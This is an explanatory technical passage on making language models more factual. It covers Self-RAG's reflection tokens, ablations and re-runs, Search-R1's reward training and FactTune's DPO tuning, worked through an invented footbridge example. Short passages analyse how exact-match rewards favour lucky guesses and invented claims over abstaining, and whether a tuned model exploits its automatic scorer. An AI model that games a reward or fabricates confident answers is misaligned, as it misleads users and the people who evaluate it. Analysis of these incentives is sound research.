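- Usefulness is an average in which grades 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, each weighted by its probability. It runs from −1 to 1, so a bad grade lowers the score.

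With a weight of 0.5, usefulness can move the total by one point from worst to best, the same as relevance or support.

Suppose a user asks who designed the Lenz footbridge, the invented bridge that a model earlier credited to Elin Varga. The search returns three passages. Passage A is the encyclopedia entry on Varga, which names her colleague Pál Somogyi as the designer. Passage B is a profile from a local history society, which mentions that Varga worked on the bridge and that it opened in 1974. Passage C is about a railway bridge nearby, designed by Otto Brandt. The generator writes one sentence from each:

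| Passage | Candidate sentence | P | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pál Somogyi designed the Lenz footbridge. | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.30 |
| B | Elin Varga designed the Lenz footbridge, which opened in 1974. | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.15 |
| C | Otto Brandt designed the Lenz footbridge. | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

For candidate A, the three support tokens have probabilities of 0.85 (full), 0.10 (partial) and 0.05 (none), so its support score is 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.90. Its usefulness grades have probabilities of 0.25 for a 5, 0.40 for a 4, 0.25 for a 3 and 0.10 for a 2, so its usefulness score is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.40. The total score is 0.30 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 2.30.

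Candidate B is more fluent and informative, and the generator assigns it a higher probability. But its passage says only that Varga worked on the bridge, not that Varga designed it. Candidate A ranks higher because of its support score.

The result depends on the weights. If the user halves the support weight to 0.5, candidate A scores 1.85 and candidate B scores 1.90, so the model credits Varga. The switch happens at a support weight of 0.625. Raising the usefulness weight above 1.25, with the others at their defaults, has the same effect. Users can change the weights without retraining the model. Asai and colleagues present this as an advantage, since someone writing a personal essay may care less about evidence than someone writing a biography. On ASQA, a higher support weight made citations more accurate but the writing less fluent.

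(P in the table is an invented average per word. If P were the product of the probabilities of all the words, it would be close to zero for most sentences, and the reflection tokens would decide almost everything.)

For longer answers, always taking the best next sentence can be a mistake, because a slightly weaker sentence may lead to a better continuation. Self-RAG therefore uses beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once (two by default). The program keeps the two best candidates for the first sentence, writes new candidates to follow each, keeps the two best results, and so on. At the end it returns the better answer.

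With this method, the model writes many more sentences than the user sees. If it searches before every sentence and uses five passages each time, it writes five candidates for the first sentence and ten for each later one. An answer of six sentences, the default limit in Asai and colleagues' code, would take 55 candidates. Short answers are simpler because the model typically searches only once. For multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, it adds up the scores for each option and chooses the option with the highest total.

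Because the scores only rank candidates, the top-ranked one can still be unsupported if the others are worse. In one output that Asai and colleagues show, the model writes that Rory Tapner, a British businessman, has been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010. According to the passage, he stepped down in 2015. The model's own token correctly marks the sentence as contradictory, but the sentence still appears in the output. Users can prevent this with a stricter setting that discards any candidate the model marks as having no support.

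### What the support token can and cannot judge

The support token records how well one passage supports one sentence. The instructions for this group told GPT-4 not to use outside knowledge to judge "whether the output is true or not". Self-RAG uses the same notion of support as FActScore but applies it to whole sentences instead of atomic claims, so a sentence with ten facts is "partially supported" whether the passage lacks one of them or nine.

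The instructions given to GPT-4 also conflict with their worked example. They reserve "fully supported" for sentences that are almost identical to part of the passage. But the example gives that label to a sentence saying that word embeddings, a way of representing words as numbers, are useful for text classification among other tasks. The passage lists several uses, including sentiment analysis, but not text classification. The label is reasonable if one knows that sentiment analysis is a kind of text classification, but the instructions rule out using outside knowledge. GPT-4 may have learned from this example to be lenient, and the critic and generator would then have learned the same leniency.

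The generator can also misjudge what a passage is about. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, it answered Sam Harris and marked the passage as relevant and the answer as fully supported. The passage was about *Lying*, a different book. The generator confused the two books both when answering and when grading, so checking the answer against the passage didn't reveal the error.

Self-RAG does not check every sentence for support. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, the model's first sentence matched the passage and got a token for full support. The model then output "continue" twice, adding that Bodrov was born in Moscow and that he is president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. The passage supports neither claim, and neither sentence has a support token. A user who saw only the tokens would see one "fully supported" and a usefulness grade of 5.

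Even a perfect support token wouldn't show whether the passage is true. Suppose the search for the Lenz footbridge also returns an old newspaper article that mistakenly credits Varga with the design. The sentence "Elin Varga designed the Lenz footbridge" would then deserve full support, just as the sentence about Somogyi does. Self-RAG writes and grades each candidate using only that candidate's passage, so it never compares the article with the encyclopedia. If both candidates have full support, the choice between them depends on relevance, usefulness and the probability of the wording.

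Misleading passages affect other systems too. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) reports that misleading documents could lead GPT-4o to the wrong verdict on a claim whether or not supporting evidence was present. Even accurate passages can mislead. One system misjudged a claim about job growth in the 2000s after retrieving correct figures for 2024.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReliableRAG* that Self-RAG and similar methods are vulnerable to false statements that closely match the question. Their method breaks each passage into short statements, such as who designed what, has a language model rate how credible each one is, and selects those that are both credible and relevant. This adds the check on truth that Self-RAG lacks, but it depends on how well the rating model detects false statements, and that model may have no more information about an obscure footbridge than the generator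 does.

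## Which parts of Self-RAG produce its gains, and do others reproduce them?

Asai and colleagues tested Self-RAG on six tasks. TriviaQA and PopQA consist of short questions, and the 1,399 PopQA questions they used are about obscure subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. In PubHealth, the model judges whether health claims are true, and in ARC-Challenge it answers multiple-choice science questions. The other two tasks, biographies and ASQA, need long answers.

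The most informative comparison is with Llama2-FT, a copy of Llama 2 7B that Asai and colleagues fine-tuned on the same prompts and answers as Self-RAG, but without the reflection tokens or inserted passages. It received passages only at test time. Any lead Self-RAG has over this model can't come simply from better training examples.

| Test | Llama2-FT 7B | Self-RAG 7B | Self-RAG 13B | ChatGPT, no retrieval |
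|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, accuracy | 48.7 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 29.3 |
| TriviaQA, accuracy | 57.3 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 74.3 |
| PubHealth, accuracy | 64.3 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 70.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 65.8 | 67.3 | 73.1 | 75.3 |
| Biographies, factual precision | 78.2 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| ASQA, exact match | 31.0 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 | 70.3 | – |

The largest gain by far is in citation precision, which measures whether the cited passages fully support what the model wrote. When Self-RAG retrieves passages for a sentence, it writes the sentence from a single passage, so it always has one to cite. Llama2-FT never saw a passage in training, so much of the 62-point gap between the two models probably reflects whether a model has learned to cite at all. ChatGPT, which also had no reflection tokens, reached a citation precision of 65.1 when given the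 passages.

Self-RAG's better citations make its answers easier to check, but the answers weren't more correct on ASQA. Its exact match score, which measures whether the expected short answers appear in the long one, was a point lower than Llama2-FT's.

In biographies, the claim error rate fell from 21.8% with Llama2-FT to 18.8% with Self-RAG. Asai and colleagues explain that the 7B model sometimes beat the 13B model on precision because it tended to write shorter, closely grounded text. They don't report how detailed the biographies were, so some of the gain over Llama2-FT may also come from writing less.

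Self-RAG's lead on short-answer questions depends on which model it is compared with. Its lead on TriviaQA shrinks from 9.1 points to 2.3 when the comparison is Alpaca 7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on general instructions, which scored 64.1 with retrieval. ChatGPT scored higher than all of them without retrieval, at 74.3, but dropped to 65.7 when it was given passages. On ASQA's exact match, Alpaca 13B with retrieval scored 34.8, ahead of both versions of Self-RAG, although Asai and colleagues write that Self-RAG was the best non-proprietary model on every task.

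### Did the other models have the same evidence?

The Google search tool returned only snippets, so Asai and colleagues used the introductions to Wikipedia articles as Self-RAG's five extra passages for biographies and trivia questions. This could matter a lot for biographies, because FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, and the introduction to a person's article contains much of what a biography needs.

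Asai and colleagues gave every model the same five passages for ASQA. For the other tasks, they say only that the standard baselines used the same retriever. The instructions in their published code run the baselines on the same input files as Self-RAG. Those files already contain the passages, which suggests the baselines had access to the extra passages. But the PopQA command sets Self-RAG to use ten passages, while the baseline command doesn't set a number, so the baselines may have read fewer.

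*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a system that filters retrieved passages and tests it on the passages that Asai and colleagues released. Plain RAG with Llama 2 7B scored 50.5 on PopQA, compared with 38.2 in the original tests, which shrinks Self-RAG's lead over plain RAG with the same base model from 16.7 points to 4.4. On biographies, plain RAG scored lower than it did originally. It got 44.9, about what Llama 2 gets with no passages, compared with 78.0 before, so the original baselines weren't all weak. Plain RAG's score can change by 10 or even 30 points depending on the prompt and settings, which is more than most of the gains that researchers measure against it.

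### Removing one part at a time

To see which parts matter, Asai and colleagues trained a smaller Self-RAG on 50,000 examples, about a third of the data. They then changed either its training or the way it answers:

| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, 50,000 examples | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| *Changes in training* | | | |
| Prompts and answers only ("no retriever") | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
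| Top passage always added, no tokens ("no critic") | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| *Changes when answering* | | | |
| No retrieval | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |
| Search only if the model outputs "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Top passage only | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Support score removed | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

The support score is the part of Self-RAG that most directly checks claims, but removing it had little effect. PopQA accuracy fell by 1.4 points, or about 20 questions. ASQA fell by 1.5 points, but on a sample of only 150 questions, where a difference that small could easily be chance. Both are the wrong tests for unsupported claims, because they measure whether the output contains a correct answer, and a support check could remove unsupported extra claims without changing that. Asai and colleagues did not run these ablations on biographies or citation precision, where the support score would be most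 likely to matter.

Retrieval matters most on PopQA, where accuracy nearly halves without it. But the model was poor at deciding when to search. PopQA's questions are about obscure subjects, so it should have searched for nearly all of them. When it searched only after outputting "yes", it scored 28.3, which recovers about a sixth of the benefit of retrieval. The low default threshold for searching makes up for this by triggering more searches. Much of Self-RAG's success on PopQA therefore comes from searching often rather than from learning when to search.

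Retrieval barely changes Self-RAG's score on PubHealth (73.5 with it, 73.0 without), so its eight-point lead over Llama2-FT on this test must come from something else. One possible source is that Self-RAG picks the option with the higher total score, while the other models generate the label as text.

Using only the top passage lowered the PopQA score by 3.7 points. This drop combines two effects, because the model sees less evidence and has fewer candidate sentences to choose from. The "no critic" version's ASQA score of 18.1 is also hard to attribute to the lack of reflection tokens, because the version trained with neither tokens nor passages scored 31.0. Adding the top passage to every training example, relevant or not, may have lowered the score.

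The amount of training data mattered more on PopQA than either change in training. The full Self-RAG scored 54.9, which is 9.4 points above the version trained on 50,000 examples. Asai and colleagues saw no comparable improvement when they increased Llama2-FT's training data from 50,000 to 150,000 examples, which suggests that learning to use passages and tokens takes more data than learning to answer.

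Self-RAG also reports a human evaluation of a small sample of outputs. Annotators found 92.5% of the PopQA answers both plausible and supported by the passage, but only 70% of the biography outputs, even after excluding outputs that the model itself had marked as having an irrelevant passage or no support. They agreed with the model's support token 90% of the time on PopQA and 85% on biographies.

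### Re-runs by other researchers

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) came closest to an independent replication with *RAGLAB*, a software framework for comparing RAG methods under the same conditions. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the published Self-RAG data. For plain RAG, they trained a second copy of each model on the same data with the special tokens removed. Both methods used the same search program and 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The results below are for Self-RAG with retrieval always on. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles.

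| Test | Plain RAG, 8B | Self-RAG, 8B | Plain RAG, 70B | Self-RAG, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, accuracy | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 45.2 |
| TriviaQA, accuracy | 64.8 | 61.8 | 73.6 | 77.6 |
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 28.2 | 23.0 | 33.8 | 40.6 |
| PubHealth, accuracy | 66.2 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| Biographies, factual precision | 83.7 | 70.6 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| ASQA, exact match | 23.8 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 46.0 |

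With the small model, Self-RAG has no clear advantage. With the large one, it leads on most tests, though Zhang and colleagues used only 500 questions from each, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. It has no clear lead on biographies, the test that bears most directly on unsupported claims, although they write that the 70B version significantly outperformed the other methods on all ten benchmarks. On biographies, the small Self-RAG had a claim error rate of 29.4%, compared with 16.3% for plain RAG, and with the large models the two were about equal. When Self-RAG used its threshold to decide when to search, its precision was even lower, at 67.0 with the small model and 77.1 with the large one.

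Zhang and colleagues supplied five passages from one search program, without the Wikipedia introductions. The missing introductions may explain part of the difference from the original biography results, but the base model and search program were also different, so we can't tell from their results which change mattered.

Some of the large model's lead may come from longer answers. On TriviaQA, the 70B Self-RAG had higher accuracy than plain RAG but a much lower F1 score, 43.4 against 74.2. F1 here measures word overlap with the reference answer, so a lot of extra text lowers it. In the original tests, a response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, which is more likely in a longer response. ASQA's exact match favors longer responses for the same reason. Asai and colleagues limited every model to 100 tokens after noticing that long outputs from one Llama 2 model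 inflated its score, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed 300.

A stricter measure can reverse the result. *FlashRAG* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), another shared framework, counted a TriviaQA answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Self-RAG scored 38.2 and standard RAG 58.8. On Natural Questions, Self-RAG was slightly ahead by the same measure, at 36.4 to 35.1. The scoring rule probably explains much of this pattern. Self-RAG's training data included about 15,500 examples from Natural Questions and none from TriviaQA, so it had more chance to learn to give the short answers that Natural Questions requires. The base models also differed, since standard RAG ran on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Self-RAG used its own trained generator. Each method scored higher on three of the six question sets tested.

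The tests of Corrective RAG help separate the effect of Self-RAG's trained weights from that of its procedure for choosing sentences. On PopQA, plain RAG running on Self-RAG's weights, with no selection among candidates, scored 52.8. The full procedure scored 54.9 in the original Self-RAG tests, so most of the benefit on this task seems to come from the weights. On biographies, the corresponding scores were 59.2 and 81.2. The 22-point gap could mean that choosing between sentences is very valuable in long answers, but the two scores come from different research groups, and plain RAG did unusually badly on biographies throughout the Corrective RAG tests.

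The same tests show that a model can match Self-RAG on PopQA without reflection tokens. Corrective RAG uses a separate model with 0.77 billion parameters to grade the retrieved passages. The system keeps the useful parts if the passages look good, searches the web instead if they look bad, and does both in unclear cases. With this method, an ordinary Llama 2 7B scored 54.9 on PopQA, the same as Self-RAG, though the grader's training data included PopQA's own labels. The ordinary model scored only 47.7 on biographies, so the method did not replace Self-RAG there. By a rough estimate, Corrective RAG took 0.51 seconds per question, compared with 0.74 for Self-RAG and 0.36 for plain RAG.

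Scores from different years are hard to compare because base models have improved so much. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that plain RAG with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 84.8 on ARC-Challenge, well above Self-RAG 13B's 73.1. On PopQA, where the answers are too obscure for most models to recall, the same setup scored 51.4, no better than much older systems.

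Self-RAG still performs respectably as a baseline in recent work. Alam and colleagues tested it on MALT, a set of rarely mentioned facts such as where a little-known person studied. With ten passages from the same Wikipedia collection, Self-RAG 7B matched the reference answer exactly 54.2% of the time, compared with 37.1% for RECOMP, which condenses the passages before the model reads them. Their own method reached 58.6% using an ordinary Llama 2 7B chat model without fine-tuning. However, it searches with several phrasings of each question and has GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, summarize the results. They report no score for plain RAG on this set.

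None of these re-runs measured citation precision, so Self-RAG's largest reported gain remains untested outside the original study.

### Rewarding correct answers instead of imitating labels

Search-R1 (2025) replaces Self-RAG's retrieval labels with online reinforcement learning. The model reasons in writing and can output a search query at any point. A program runs the query and adds the retrieved passages to the text, and the model continues until it gives a short final answer. The reward is 1 if that answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training uses this reward to make the whole sequence of steps more or less likely, including the decisions to search and the wording of the queries. As with Self-RAG, the retrieved passages don't count towards the loss.

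Rewarding correct answers teaches a model when to search. Suppose a model can name the designer of the Lenz footbridge in 10% of attempts without a search and 60% of attempts with one. Attempts with a search earn 0.6 on average and the others 0.1, so training makes searching more likely on questions like this. If the model is asked for the capital of France, it earns about 1 either way, so training does little to encourage searching. How much searching raises the reward therefore depends on what this particular model can recall, which GPT-4's labels could not reflect. Training can also improve the model's queries, because better-worded ones earn more.

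The reward is much less informative about support. Suppose the correct answer is Pál Somogyi and the model makes four attempts:

- It finds the encyclopedia entry and answers "Pál Somogyi". The reward is 1.
- It finds only a passage about the railway bridge, invents a partnership between Somogyi and that bridge's designer, and answers "Pál Somogyi". The reward is 1.
- It finds nothing useful and answers "Elin Varga". The reward is 0.
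- It finds nothing useful and answers "I don't know". The reward is 0.

Training rewards a grounded answer and a lucky guess equally, and it gives the model no reason to prefer abstaining over a wrong guess. It therefore builds in the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described. The reward also doesn't depend on anything the model writes before its final answer, including the invented partnership.

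Whether such training reduces wrong answers depends on how often the model abstained before. If it always answered, each additional correct answer means one fewer wrong answer. But suppose a model first gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines the other 30. If training teaches it to answer everything and it then gets 45 right, it gets 55 wrong, so its accuracy and its wrong-answer rate both rise by 15 points. Search-R1's main results are exact-match scores, which would show the rise in accuracy but not the rise in wrong answers.

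R3-RAG also rewards finding relevant documents, so the second attempt above would receive a lower reward because its search failed. But a model could still find the right article and then write something the article doesn't support, since neither reward compares the text with the passages. Comparing them would require a checker for the model's claims at every step of training, which is slower than comparing two names and adds the checker's mistakes to the reward.

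## How does preference tuning make a model more factual?

Checking claims is slow, but that matters less if the checker scores a fixed collection of answers once, before training starts. The model can then learn from those scores. Tian and colleagues published the first full version of this approach in November 2023 and a revised version at ICLR in 2024. Their method, which later papers call FactTune, trains a model to prefer more accurate answers to less accurate ones.

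The finished model still answers from parametric knowledge, so training can only change which claims it tends to make.

### From sampled answers to preference pairs

FactTune builds its training data in five steps:

1. A language model writes several answers to each prompt. It picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. GPT-3.5 splits every answer into atomic claims.
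3. A scoring program gives each claim a score from 0 to 1.
4. The program averages the claim scores to get a score for the whole answer.
5. The program compares every two answers to the same prompt. The one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer in a preference pair. Ties drop out.

Suppose a model writes four biographies of Elin Varga, the invented engineer, and they score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. They form six pairs, one of which is a tie, leaving five preference pairs. In the ICLR version, Tian and colleagues used ten biographies for each of 288 people, which gives up to 12,960 pairs. A professional fact-checker who spent nine minutes on each biography would need about 430 hours to check them all.

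The label on a pair records only which answer scored higher. A pair with scores of 0.61 and 0.60 therefore counts as much as one with 0.9 and 0.3, even though a single mistake by the scorer could reverse the first pair's label. Like factual precision, the average favors short answers, so the labels don't discourage a model from writing less.

### Two ways to score a claim

FactTune comes in two main versions, which differ only in how they score claims. FactTune-FS uses FActScore and Wikipedia. FactTune-MC (for "model confidence") uses no reference text. Here is how each version would score the claim that Elin Varga designed the Lenz footbridge.

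For FactTune-FS, the program fetches passages from the encyclopedia entry on Varga and puts them in a prompt with the claim and the words "True or False?". It then compares the probabilities that a small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, gives to the two words. The entry credits Pál Somogyi with the design, so the model should give "False" the higher probability, and the claim would score 0. The true claim about the cello would also score 0.

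This checker makes mistakes. Min and colleagues found that a Llama checker of this kind overestimated ChatGPT's factual precision by 17 points, though adding a second test brought the error below one point. An overestimate that is the same for every answer doesn't change the pairs, because they depend only on how the answers rank. But errors that affect some answers more than others can mislabel a pair.

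For FactTune-MC, GPT-3.5 turns the claim into the question "Who designed the Lenz footbridge?" and a language model answers it 20 times. The program groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring minor words such as "the". Suppose nine answers name Varga, six name Somogyi, three name Otto Brandt and two give other names. The largest group has nine of the 20 answers, so the claim scores 0.45.

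The claim would get about the same score if the biography had credited Somogyi, because the question would be the same. FactTune-MC measures whether the model answers that question consistently, not whether the biography gave the same answer. Training on these scores can teach a model to write about Varga's birthplace, where its answers agree, instead of the bridge, where they don't, but it does little to teach the model which designer to name. FactTune-FS can teach both, because it scores the right name above the wrong one.

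The ICLR version adds a variant, FactTune-EC, that uses "expected confidence", which squares each group's share of the answers and adds the squares. In Tian and colleagues' example, a model gives 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year with probability 0.7 and 1953 with 0.3, so the score is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the score is the chance that a randomly drawn answer is right. The footbridge question would score 0.32. Both confidence scores depend on calibration, so a false answer the model has learned well will score highly.

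The scores also depend on how GPT-3.5 words the questions. Tian and colleagues explain that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" should become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" rather than "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?". A model might answer the vaguer question with "basketball" half the time, so its confidence would look low even if it knew he plays the cello. Medical claims are harder to convert. One of the examples they gave GPT-3.5 turns a statement about breast cancer symptoms into a yes-or-no question that names the symptom. With only two likely answers, the largest group of matching answers will almost always contain at least half of them. The question also hints at the answer, so the score is probably a poor measure of what the model knows.

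Grouping the answers with the crude word match worked better than using GPT-3.5 to identify which answers meant the same thing. In the preprint, the word match led to 84.0% factual precision on biographies and GPT-3.5 to 79.4%. Tian and colleagues suspect that the word match errs consistently in one direction while GPT-3.5 can err in either, and that errors in both directions would distort a ranking more.

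### The DPO loss

FactTune's last step is to train on the pairs with DPO. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

and training lowers its average over all the pairs. The terms are:

- **x, y⁺ and y⁻** are the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.
- **π(y|x)** is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words.
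- **π_ref(y|x)** is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began. FactTune first fine-tunes the model on all the sampled answers, good and bad, and uses the result as the reference.
- **log [π / π_ref]** measures how much training has changed an answer's probability. It is zero if nothing has changed, positive if the answer has become likelier and negative if it has become less likely.
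- **β** is a positive number that sets how strongly these changes count.
- **σ** is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it gives the probability that y⁺ is the better answer, as implied by the model's changes so far.

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both logs are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and cuts the probability of the rejected one to a quarter. The logs become 0.69 and −1.39, a difference of 2.08, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.208), or 0.59. With β at 0.5, the same changes would reduce the loss to 0.30. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference because smaller changes are enough to reduce the loss.

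The formula comes from reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal, which is to earn a high reward r without drifting far from the reference model. The model that does this best has the form

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

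r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

They then assume that the chance of y⁺ being preferred is σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards for the two answers. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to describe choices between two options. Z(x) is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves the expression inside the DPO loss. A developer can therefore train on the pairs directly, without using a separate reward model or generating new answers during training.

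Training also focuses more on the pairs the model gets wrong. Each pair's influence is proportional to σ(r⁻ − r⁺), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, calculated from the model's current probabilities. This weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred answer's reward rises above the rejected answer's. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

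The loss has a weakness, which is that it depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the preferred answer falls to half its original probability and the rejected one to a sixteenth, the loss is the same as in the example above, although both answers have become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that this happens even in very simple cases. They trained models on one prompt with one-word answers, and in every run the preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point. Teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. A model tuned for factuality could likewise become less likely to write either biography in a pair and more likely to write a third that no program has checked.

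*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out another problem. DPO raises the probability of every sentence in the preferred answer, including the false ones, and lowers it for every sentence in the rejected answer, including the true ones, because an answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its sentences. If the better biography of Varga has four accurate sentences but wrongly credits Varga with the bridge, training makes that error more likely too. Across thousands of pairs, false sentences should appear more often in rejected answers, so training still pushes the model towards accuracy overall, but the signal is noisy.

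### What FactTune did to the answers

Tian and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2 on writing short biographies of well-known people and answering questions about medical conditions, such as what the common symptoms of a stroke are. The preprint used 355 people and 200 conditions, with 59 people and 50 conditions kept for testing. The ICLR version used 463 people and 295 conditions, with 125 and 100 kept for testing. No person or condition used for testing appeared in training, so memorizing the training answers wouldn't help.

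These are the ICLR results. "Correct" and "incorrect" are the average numbers of claims per answer, according to FActScore. For medical answers, claims also had to be relevant to count as correct.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Precision | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, fine-tuned only | 13.54 | 6.54 | 69.6% | 9.96 | 6.86 | 60.0% |
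| Llama-1, FactTune-FS | 14.51 | 3.74 | 81.2% | 12.60 | 4.18 | 74.6% |
| Llama-1, FactTune-MC | 9.74 | 2.42 | 81.9% | 11.51 | 5.56 | 66.8% |
| Llama-2, fine-tuned only | 13.47 | 6.49 | 68.7% | 10.68 | 6.22 | 62.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.41 | 6.30 | 77.4% | 9.61 | 6.69 | 61.9% |
| Llama-2, FactTune-FS | 19.32 | 2.76 | 88.0% | 13.29 | 2.97 | 80.9% |
| Llama-2, FactTune-MC | 11.74 | 3.51 | 78.3% | 12.94 | 5.26 | 70.6% |

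The "fine-tuned only" models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same sampled answers but without DPO. FactTune-FS made 39% to 57% fewer incorrect claims than these models and more correct ones in all four cases. The gain in precision therefore didn't come from writing less, even though the labels would have allowed that.

FactTune-MC got some of its precision that way. On biographies with Llama-1, it reached 81.9% precision, slightly above FactTune-FS, but its correct claims fell from 13.5 to 9.7, as one would expect if it had mostly learned which topics to avoid. In the other three comparisons, FactTune-FS led by 8 to 10 points.

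The weakest result for FactTune-MC is in the preprint. On medical questions, Llama-1's precision rose from 63.0% to 64.2%, but the number of incorrect claims also rose, from 6.3 to 6.9, because the answers were longer. A precision gain that small on 50 conditions could easily be due to chance. The ICLR version, with twice as many test conditions, shows a larger gain, from 60.0% to 66.8%.

The comparison between the two versions is somewhat unfair to FactTune-MC, since FActScore both labeled the training pairs for FactTune-FS and graded the final answers. FactTune-MC was also at a disadvantage with Llama-2, because all the confidence scores came from Llama-1 and so didn't measure Llama-2's own confidence. The sampled answers came from Llama-1 too, so Llama-2 wasn't trained on its own answers.

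Tian and colleagues also compared FactTune with two methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. Inference-time intervention shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with correct statements, and DoLa contrasts the predictions of the model's later and earlier layers. Both versions of FactTune had higher precision than either method in every comparison. Using DoLa on top of FactTune-FS raised precision by another 2 to 4 points in three of four cases and lowered it by about one point in the other.

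### From precision to error reduction

The figures that papers usually quote from this work are error reductions. Factual precision converts to a claim error rate by subtracting it from 1, and the relative reduction is

(old error rate − new error rate) / old error rate

In the preprint, Llama-2-Chat had a precision of 74.8% on biographies, and Llama-2 with FactTune-FS had 89.5%. The error rate fell from 25.2% to 10.5%, a 58% reduction. On medical questions, precision rose from 63.6% to 78.3%, so the error rate fell from 36.4% to 21.7%, a 40% reduction. Precision rose by 14.7 points in both cases, and the percentage reduction in errors was larger for biographies only because Llama-2-Chat made fewer errors there to begin with.

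The published figures changed from version to version:

| Version | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop abstract, 2023 | over 50% | 20–30% |
| Preprint abstract, 2023 | 58% | 40% |
| ICLR abstract, 2024 | 53% | 50% |
| Calculated from the ICLR results | 47% | 50% |

Tian and colleagues draw the comparison with existing chat-style training or decoding methods in their workshop abstract, and with Llama-2-Chat in the preprint and ICLR abstracts.

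The 53% reduction in the ICLR abstract doesn't match the paper's own results. The error rate on biographies fell from 22.6% to 12.0%, a reduction of 47%. The new rate is 53% of the old one, so the abstract may give the share of errors left instead of the share removed. On medical questions, the error rate halved, so both shares are 50%.

Other changes between the versions are harder to explain. Llama-1 with FactTune-FS scored 81.2% on biographies in both versions, but the fine-tuned model it started from scored 56.8% in the earlier version and 69.6% in the later one. This shrinks the error reduction from 56% to 38%. The later version uses new test sets with about twice as many people and conditions, but Tian and colleagues don't say why the scores changed so much.

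The choice of Llama-2-Chat as the baseline matters even more. Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant, trained with human feedback to follow all kinds of instructions. The FactTune model in this comparison started from plain Llama-2 and trained only on biographies or medical answers, so the two differ in much more than factuality training. When Tian and colleagues applied FactTune-FS to Llama-2-Chat itself, precision rose from 77.4% to 82.1% on biographies and from 61.9% to 66.7% on medical questions, which reduced errors by 21% and 13%. A developer making an existing chat model more accurate should expect error reductions closer to these than to 50%.

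### Did people find the answers more accurate?

Since FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final grades, the model could have learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check 25 answers from Llama-1 before FactTune-FS and 25 after. Each checker received the prompt, the answer and the title of a Wikipedia article, then counted the facts and the errors.

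| Task | Graded by | Before | After | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 63% |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 76% |
| Medical questions | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 52% |
| Medical questions | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 58% |

Human checkers also found a large improvement on both tasks, so FactTune-FS did more than exploit flaws in the automatic scorer. FActScore's estimate of the improvement was somewhat larger than theirs. The samples were small, though, and the human checkers also used Wikipedia, so they couldn't catch errors that appear in Wikipedia itself. The human evaluation also left out FactTune-MC, so it doesn't show how much of FactTune-FS's lead comes from being graded by the same scorer used to train it.

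A third evaluation used GPT-4 to count errors in the answers. Its average counts correlated with FActScore's across models, and were also lower after FactTune-FS.

### Changes in style

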